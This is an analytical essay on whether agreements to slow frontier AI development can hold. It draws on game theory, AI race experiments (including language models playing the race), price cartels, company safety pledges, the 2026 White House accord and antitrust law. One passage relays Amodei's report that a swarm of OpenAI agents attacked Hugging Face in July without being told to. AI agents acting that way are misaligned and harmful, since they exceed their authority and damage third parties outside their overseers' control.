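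Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download and run them. An outsider that starts with one can skip most of the training. The proposal limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations, which 16 chips could perform in about five months. Members could stop publishing new models but couldn't recall the ones already released. Scher and colleagues say that if someone had already trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, the coalition would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which would be more invasive. The plan is therefore much stronger if it begins before anyone publishes such a model.

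Better methods would also weaken the chip controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability has been falling by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a task that now takes 16 H100s would take a fifth of one, which an ordinary home computer could provide.

This is why the proposal also bans some AI research. Members would prohibit their citizens from helping with such research abroad, and researchers who moved to an outside country to continue it could face arrest. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to make up for the shortage through better methods. That may be right, but the bans would also mean that countries give up more by joining, especially those with large AI industries.

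An agreement among companies has a similar problem with newcomers. In an example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, the stable cartel has three members whether the industry has four firms or thousands, so the cartel matters less as the industry grows. The cost of frontier AI keeps the number of developers small for now. But if the leading companies agreed to slow down, investors would have more reason to back a company outside the agreement, and that company could hire people from the members.

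Cloud companies and chipmakers could refuse to supply the newcomer, although competition law might prevent this. The newcomer might also be able to turn to Chinese suppliers. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes China as rapidly improving its AI chips and expanding its cloud services around the world. American suppliers could therefore do little to enforce an agreement that China had not joined.

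### An outsider that could win

A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could save money and still benefit from a healthier ozone layer, but it couldn't use its CFCs to dominate the members. A developer that stayed outside an AI agreement might benefit from the members' restraint and also win the race.

Suppose the ten-party example also includes a prize worth 10. The developers share it equally if all of them hold back, but a lone outsider would win all of it. Each developer now gets 7.5 + 1 = 8.5 if all ten hold back, while one that leaves gets 9 + 10 = 19. The penalty needed to keep it in therefore rises from 1.5 to 10.5. The trade restrictions described above would reduce a lone outsider's payoff by only 3.6, which is enough to deter a free rider but much too little to deter a developer that expects to win the prize.

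An outsider may also do far more damage than in the original example, where nine members out of ten still produce 90 percent of the possible benefit. If the danger depends on the most capable system, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, nine careful developers may achieve almost nothing while the tenth carries on. Those that stay out are also likely to be the least worried about the danger. MIRI warns that members who doubted they could stop an outsider might abandon the agreement and join the race.

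Scher and colleagues therefore insist that a halt must extend to all countries, even though MIRI argues that not all of them have to join. The two claims are compatible only if the coalition can stop nonmembers that refuse to halt, whereas an environmental treaty can tolerate a few outsiders. The coalition's main method is to deny them chips. If that failed, members could turn to sanctions and would have to be ready, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks or military force.

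## How unenforced agreements fare in experiments and cartels

Game theory predicts what parties would do if each followed its own interest exactly. Real people and companies may behave better or worse. Rival AI developers have not yet tried to keep an agreement to slow down, so the closest evidence comes from experiments in which people play simplified races for small sums, and from companies that secretly agree to fix prices.

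### The idealised AI race game

The experiments build on a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In each round, a developer chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs 1 and moves the developer forward one step. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves it forward 1.5 steps. Two developers also share a market income of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, so a developer earns the following per round:

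| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The developer that finishes first also wins a large prize. But unsafe development may lead to a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has earned, and the risk rises with the share of rounds in which it developed unsafely.

The original version of this game, which Han and his co-authors later used to study penalties, also includes developers that start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Copying is a simple form of the threat to resume the race. It barely helps in a short race, because by the time the copier reacts, its rival has a lead and goes on to win the prize. In a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the prize, copiers do well and resist careless rivals better than developers that are always safe, unless outsiders are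 likely to discover unsafe work.

Han and colleagues also find, though only with simulated developers, that adding more developers widens the range of risks in which carelessness spreads against their common interest, because one careless developer is enough to beat all the careful ones.

### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the game. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company racing against one anonymous competitor. After every round, both saw what the other had chosen and how far ahead or behind they were. The players could not talk or make promises to each other.

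Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The session took about 20 minutes, and players received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

Only a winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a disaster. The chance of disaster was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds the player had been unsafe in. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Of the people who finished, 97 faced a maximum of 10 percent, 104 faced 60 percent and 139 faced 90 percent.

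If each player makes the same choice in every round, Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these average earnings for the whole race:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, the players have nothing to agree on, because both earn slightly more by being unsafe. Once it reaches 51.5 percent, a player does best by being safe if its rival is safe, but until it passes 92.1 percent, a player still does best by being unsafe if its rival is unsafe. Between those levels the players are in an assurance game, where it is stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe. They need much less trust as the risk rises within this range. At 60 percent, a player should be safe only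 if it thinks its rival is at least 68 percent likely to be safe, while at 90 percent a 3 percent chance is enough.

Always playing safe is no longer an equilibrium when players can react to each other. Against a player who always plays safe, a rival can play unsafe once, play safe for the rest of the race, and win by half a step at little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the other player, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. With these four strategies, the only equilibria at 10 and 60 percent involve unsafe play. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other.

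That last result depends partly on an odd feature of the game. A copier that meets an unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it never wins and never risks a disaster. In a real AI race, losing to a careless rival would not protect a developer from disaster.

### What people did

People responded much less to the risk than the theory predicts. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the simulation that accompanies the experiment, and its main setting can be compared with what people chose from the second round onward:

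| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices in the simulation | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

At the two lower risks, people were more careful than the simulated players. At 90 percent risk, where very little trust should have been enough for people to play safe, they were still unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference.

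The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after the first results surprised them. In that group, 69 percent of participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, so the drop from 64 to 56 percent may be partly due to who took part. The drop was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

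Attitude to risk did not predict whether people developed unsafely either. The experiment measured it before the race by having each person choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a coin flip between very different amounts.

The best predictor of whether a player would be unsafe was what the rival had done in the previous round. In one version of the analysis, the odds of a player being unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. Players who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later.

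The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just been safe, the odds of unsafe play were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need to be tested on new players.

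If the pattern holds up, a party that has held back and fallen behind would be the most tempted to leave an agreement, and it is also the party whose participation the agreement most depends on.

Pham and colleagues repeated the main analysis on the same data and got almost identical estimates. This rules out a calculation error, but it doesn't show whether a second experiment would produce the same result.

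The experiment is also a poor test of how people respond to a shared catastrophe, because a disaster hurt only the player who caused it. The prize was worth £2, and it is hard to know how larger stakes would change behaviour, since both winning and losing would matter more. The finding most likely to carry over is that players tend to respond to a rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people often use similar copying strategies in ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

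### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share for people was 56 percent.

GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices 54 percent of the time, about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was a weak predictor of its choices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices 33 percent of the time overall, in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its choices fit the table of earnings better than people's did.

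People also varied more than GPT-5-nano. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by the players' moves and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, but three of them accounted for 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races.

A short instruction telling a model that it was playing a very risk-tolerant executive, instead of a very cautious one, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, attitude to risk, measured beforehand, had almost no connection with how they played.

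It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison, which may have done much better.

These results show how particular models act under particular instructions, which would be useful to a company or government that let an AI system recommend how to respond to a rival. Researchers could also use models to find confusing instructions before paying people to take part. But the results are poor evidence of what executives or ministers would do, because sixty runs of one model are closer to one person playing sixty times than to sixty people. A different prompt could also make the model play like a different person.

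### Talk and penalties

The players in the AI race could not discuss what to do. Older experiments suggest that discussion matters a good deal, even when nobody can enforce the resulting agreement.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied groups that shared a common resource, such as a fishery. Each member gains by taking more, but the whole group loses if everybody does. They compared three arrangements:

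- The players could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not punish each other.
- They could repeatedly punish each other but could not talk.
- They could talk once and then punish each other.

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom reports that isolated, anonymous people take too much from a shared resource, and that letting them talk reduces this and raises their joint earnings. Standard theory, by contrast, predicts that talk alone should change nothing.

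Other researchers have since found that talking has the same effect in several kinds of social dilemma. The evidence for punishment is more mixed. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes an experiment by Ostrom and others in which players moved around a simulated landscape collecting tokens. Talking helped more than penalties did. A likely reason is that a group that has not agreed on a rule has no clear idea whom to punish or why.

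Talk probably helps people cooperate in experiments for several reasons, and only some of them apply to an AI race. People in a laboratory may keep a promise because breaking it feels wrong and keeping it costs them a few dollars. A chief executive who feels the same way also has investors to answer to, and officials who make a promise for a government share power with others who did not make it. But players also use talk to learn what the others intend and to settle on a common rule, and companies in an assurance game need both.

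### A danger that starts at an unknown point

In the fishery experiments, harm increased gradually as participants took more. AI developers may instead face a threshold beyond which everyone suffers a disaster. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested such a case in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten could propose a common target and make nonbinding pledges to contribute toward it. If the group contributed too little, every member lost money.

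When players knew how much the group needed to contribute, most groups avoided the disaster. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when players knew only a range for the total needed, cooperation collapsed. They still proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than that and contributed even less.

To see why, suppose each member loses 15 in a disaster and saves 1 by contributing one unit less. If the group is exactly at a known threshold, holding back that unit causes the disaster, so the member saves 1 and loses 15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 units, holding back one unit raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The member then saves 1 and loses 0.15 on average, so holding back is the better choice and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

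With these numbers, a member has reason to contribute only if the range is narrower than 15 units. *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, found a similar dividing line. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide. Slightly better knowledge of the threshold therefore helps only if it narrows the range past the dividing line.

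This makes an agreement to stop just short of dangerous AI less likely to hold, because nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous. A limit that everybody can observe, such as an amount of computing power, would let developers see whether someone had broken the agreement. But it would not restore the fear that made groups in the experiments cooperate, because a developer could still think going slightly over the limit was almost certainly harmless.

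### How price cartels catch cheats

Laboratory games last minutes, but price-fixing cartels show what happens when companies with a lot of money at stake try to keep an agreement for years. Members promise to charge high prices or limit sales, though each could earn more by secretly undercutting the others. No court will enforce the promise, and in most countries making it is a crime.

George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that a cartel's main problem is detecting secret price cuts. Members usually can't see the prices their rivals offer, so they have to infer cheating from their own lost sales. But customers also leave for ordinary reasons. A member that cheats and takes five customers from each of ten rivals gains fifty, while each rival may mistake its small loss for normal turnover.

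According to Stigler, cartels are easiest to police when buyers report prices fully and accurately. His example is a government that opens sealed bids in public. This is meant to keep suppliers honest, but it also shows cartel members at once whether anyone has undercut them. Like sellers who can't see each other's prices, AI developers who can see only a rival's released models would find it hard to tell whether the rival has broken an agreement. An embedded evaluator would let them find out, as public bid openings do for a cartel.

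Edward Green and Robert Porter studied what firms can do if they never get such clear evidence. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), each firm sees only the market price, which falls when somebody cheats but also when demand is weak. The firms agree that whenever the price falls low enough, they will fight a price war of fixed length and then return to the agreement. In equilibrium, nobody cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms have to fight them because otherwise each would start to cheat.

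Gan leaves false alarms out of his model, but we can use his payoffs to estimate the harm they might do. Suppose two developers play the yearly game and value next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's. Inspectors raise an alarm in half the years when either developer cheats and in a tenth of the years when neither does. After an alarm, both developers race for a set time, then return to restraint.

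| Length of the race after an alarm | Does it deter cheating? | Average yearly payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One year | No | – |
| Two years | Yes | 2.28 |
| Forever | Yes | 1.79 |

With no false alarms, the payoff would be 2.5. Two years of racing are enough to deter cheating, and threatening to race forever only increases the loss from each false alarm. The table assumes that both developers survive each race and neither gains a lasting lead.

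### How long cartels last

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many studies of real cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). The cartels lasted about five years on average, but few were close to that average. Many collapsed within a year or so, while others lasted a decade or more. So companies can keep an agreement that no court will enforce, sometimes for years.

Cheating ended some cartels, but less often than Stigler's argument might suggest. The larger problems were new competitors and changes in the market that made the old terms out of date. Members then had to renegotiate how much each could sell, and some price wars were part of that bargaining. The cartels that survived tended to have an organisation that could monitor members and adjust the terms.

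In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), the same two economists studied recent international cartels. Those that had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short were less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up of their own accord. Retaliation may not have caused those breakups, since a cartel already in trouble has more cheating to punish. Still, the finding suggests that a threat of retaliation is most useful if members rarely have to carry it out.

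Known cartels may give a misleading picture of how long cartels usually last. Economists can study those that authorities caught and those that operated openly when cartels were legal, but nobody knows how many others fell apart unnoticed or are still running.

### From price-fixing to an AI race

Some differences suggest that an AI agreement would be easier to keep than a cartel's. A cartel has to hide from the authorities and its customers, so it can't openly hire inspectors or publish its terms. AI developers with their governments' permission could do both, and there are few of them. A cartel's members also gain only money, while the developers would be reducing a danger to themselves as well.

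A member that cheats on a cartel gains some extra sales, but one secret discount can't win it the market forever. Once the others notice, all the members can cut prices and later try to cooperate again. The history of cartels is therefore most relevant to an agreement between closely matched companies whose leads are small and temporary. It is much less relevant to one between two governments that each believe the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other.

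The causes of cartel failure apply to AI better than the average cartel lifespan of five years does. New companies and changing conditions end cartels even in industries as settled as cement or sugar. In AI, the cost of reaching a given capability falls every year, and a company's position can change within months. An agreement with fixed terms would go out of date much faster than a cartel's price list, so developers would need a way to revise it without starting a dispute each time over who gets to be ahead.

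## What AI companies have pledged

AI companies have published safety policies, joint commitments and essays that call for restraint in similar words, but some of these pledges would hold better than others. For each one, it helps to ask what the company has promised, whether anyone could see it break the promise, what would happen if it did, who is free to ignore the arrangement, and whether keeping the promise is in the company's interest.

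### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts AI models into safety levels and requires stronger protection at each higher level. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes the policy as it stood in mid-2025. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons, Anthropic had to tighten its security and block dangerous answers. If Anthropic couldn't do so immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

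The policy faced a small test in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be that dangerous. He was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were about to release their own models. He delayed the release anyway. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared. Anthropic kept its promise, but the delay was short, and only the company judged whether the model had passed.

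In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The narrower pledge is easier to believe, because a company with a long lead loses little by pausing. It also gives everyone else less assurance, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

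OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

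These clauses resemble the threat to resume the race, but they are poor deterrents. A careless company loses little when OpenAI relaxes its safeguards too, unless it fears an accident at OpenAI. OpenAI's clause also takes effect only when a rival releases a model, which may be months after the rival built it. If every company may relax its safeguards in response to the least careful one, a single careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

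### The July statement and the September replies

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asks for government support but makes no promise. The signatories say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

Nobody can break such a statement, so its value lies in what the signatories learn about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such common knowledge is one of the conditions Abraham and colleagues set for cooperation. But the employees did not commit their companies, and a company that intended to cheat would also want its rivals to believe it favoured restraint.

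Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He thought that even an extra year or two spent making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the risk.

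His plan has three steps:

1. Each company brings in embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some coordination between companies would need government support, and that pacing does not mean halting training.

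Three rivals replied within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Only Altman added a promise, saying OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators too.

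Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Rivals would then wait longer to see each other's progress, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The two chief executives endorsed "pacing" on the same day, but they may have meant policies with opposite effects on an agreement.

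David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules meant to control it so that they serve its own interests. The dare is a weak test, because a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown may still refuse to slow down alone. A player in a prisoner's dilemma is normally in this position, as is a distrustful player in an assurance game.

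Altman gave a fuller answer two days after the essay. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he considered the older safety policies too focused on the release of finished models. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman accepted that such measures would slow the company down, but OpenAI writes and judges the safety cases itself.

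### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text at length. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems
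- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The text makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely" but does not commit it to holding back as long as the others do. A signatory could meet every requirement while developing at full speed, and it would have no claim against another signatory that ignored the requirements.

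The companies would also find it hard to check on each other. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and each company's auditors report to its own board. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Trump himself described the approach as "self-policing".

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every frontier developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, companies have little reason to break the accord, because it requires little that they weren't already doing. Barrett's theory of treaties predicts this kind of success, in which an agreement attracts all the major parties because it requires little of them. Developers in China and smaller American companies remain outside the accord, but because it doesn't limit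 the speed of development, the signatories lose almost no ground to them.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December officials and the companies set some, as Reuters reported in a story carried by CNA (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
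| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These deadlines make part of the accord easier to check. Outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor sees everything it needs to. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

### A standards body without a government

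The signatories also promised to meet and develop common standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei's first essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with the other two companies (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

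The rest comes from unnamed people and describes a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, it would turn the companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards. The companies had not decided whether the body would do the testing itself.

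That would fix a weakness in the pledges, since nobody can detect a breach of a promise to be "robust". But *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine and expel its members, and those penalties work because federal law requires most brokers to belong. An AI company could leave a voluntary body that tried to fine it.

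### The announcements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five elements for an American law:

- risk assessments
- mandatory testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent AI systems from building their successors entirely by themselves
- a broader rule for pacing the frontier.

According to UA.News, Amodei considered two forms for the broader rule. The law could limit the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities, or it could block models that reach certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second. It is close to the risk ceiling, which did much worse than a limit on research computing when Gan simulated a foreign rival racing at full speed. Amodei's preference is easier to defend if export controls or an agreement would slow the foreign rival too.

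Anthropic also took steps of its own, postponing the initial training, or pretraining, of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

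The delay is modest compared with the recent acceleration. Earlier in November, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year, it would still improve about 1.8 times as fast over that year as the year before. It will lose less than that, because smaller-scale research continues. But a company with a three-month lead over a rival could lose nearly half of it by making no progress for six weeks.

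Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law requiring all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's release dates are a rough guide to the difference. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models 48 days later, on 9 November. At that pace, a 14-day wait would keep researchers on the previous model less than a third of the time. With a 60-day wait, they would always be at least one model behind, because the next model would arrive before they could use the last one.

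Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay had happened. Nobody outside had seen the original date, and Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to start. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day rule. The article concedes that before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it stated in a legal filing that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and that a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Securities law therefore gives outsiders some reason to believe that Anthropic moved the date, but no right to hold it to the new one.

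OpenAI published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI said it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

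OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options. OpenAI promised to publish its progress on this measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

This could help rivals see an acceleration before a model's release, as Fudenberg and Koh recommend. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that labs calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. A sudden improvement in one company's figures would still be informative if the company kept the same method. Someone would have to check that it did, and that it had included its best internal model.

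UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain in its statement what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. This is a strong statement of values, but nobody could catch the company violating it until very late.

### Whether holding back alone can pay

Anthropic's delay makes sense for a self-interested company if restraint brings its own rewards. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies take more interest in a practice after a few people mention it. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

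In Gan's original example, a reward worth more than 0.7 to any side that held back would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did. But the reward may go only to a side that is more careful than its rivals. In that case, it raises only the payoff for holding back alone, and a side whose rival already holds back still gains 0.7 by advancing. Competition for a good reputation can therefore spread a practice that requires little sacrifice, but it may fail to sustain a demanding one after everyone in the industry has adopted it.

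Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of whether investors saw the delay as a serious loss. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that a major index provider added them to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also pushes its rivals toward superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set an example without leading, although he thinks the leader does so more effectively. These admissions make it harder to justify staying ahead in order to set an example.

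### One-sided steps, matching promises and agreements

The pledges differ in how much they depend on what others do. A company takes a one-sided step whether or not anyone follows. In a matching promise, a company copies a rival's commitment without making a deal with that rival. In an actual agreement, the parties commit together.

| | Worth keeping if rivals don't? | Would rivals notice a breach? | Can rivals respond by withdrawing something? |
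|---|---|---|---|
| **One-sided steps**, such as Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's September pause | Only if reputation or added safety outweighs the lost ground | Probably not, without an evaluator's report | No, because they gave nothing in return |
| **Matching promises**, such as embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably, because evaluators slow development little | Yes, if evaluators may say publicly that they have lost access | Yes, they can end their own evaluators' access |
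| **Agreements**, such as the White House accord | Probably, because it adds little to what signatories already did | A missed deadline, yes; weak controls, probably not | In principle, but the text plans no response |

The matching promise about evaluators comes closest to meeting the conditions for a self-enforcing agreement. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is encouraging because it gave rivals information about the company's internal progress, and the finding was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. But the evaluators' independence still matters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for $1 billion over five years. A rival might reasonably doubt a clean report from an assessor the company pays so much.

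Evaluators alone don't slow anyone down, though. None of these pledges commits several companies to a shared pace, so there is no joint restraint that the threat of retaliation could protect. If Anthropic restarted its training early, OpenAI could not resume racing in response, because it never agreed to stop. OpenAI's own pause in September had separate reasons. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that the leading companies kept releasing advanced models after the calls to slow down, which none of them had promised not to do.

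### When the law forbids the agreement

A joint speed limit would fill this gap, but it could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts apply one of two tests. Some agreements, including price fixing and bare agreements between competitors to limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that the court doesn't consider whether they had good effects. For other kinds of cooperation, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

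The outcome would probably depend on which test the court applied. A court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and Holland & Knight doubts that a safety justification would then make it lawful. In a 1978 case the firm cites, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

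The wording of an agreement also affects its legal risk. Companies that promise to slow down together face much more risk than companies that jointly fund safety research and each set their own pace. Amodei's plan also raises the possibility of common limits on training or on using AI to improve AI, and each would bring its own legal questions.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under antitrust law's rule of reason. Companies that notify the government in advance also face smaller damages if they lose. The Act could protect a joint safety laboratory, but probably not a promise to train fewer models.

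The companies disagree on how much this matters. Amodei wants a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving the public more confidence in its work, and he mentioned independent auditors. These views are compatible, because a company can hire an evaluator, write a safety case or delay its own training without asking a rival, but it needs legal cover to tell a rival that it will slow down if the rival does.

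Antitrust law therefore leaves companies free to take steps independently, but exposes them to legal risk when they coordinate in ways that could make restraint last. Rivals might need to agree on a pace of development, share information about their progress, and decide together how to treat a company that breaks the rules, all of which a cartel would also do.

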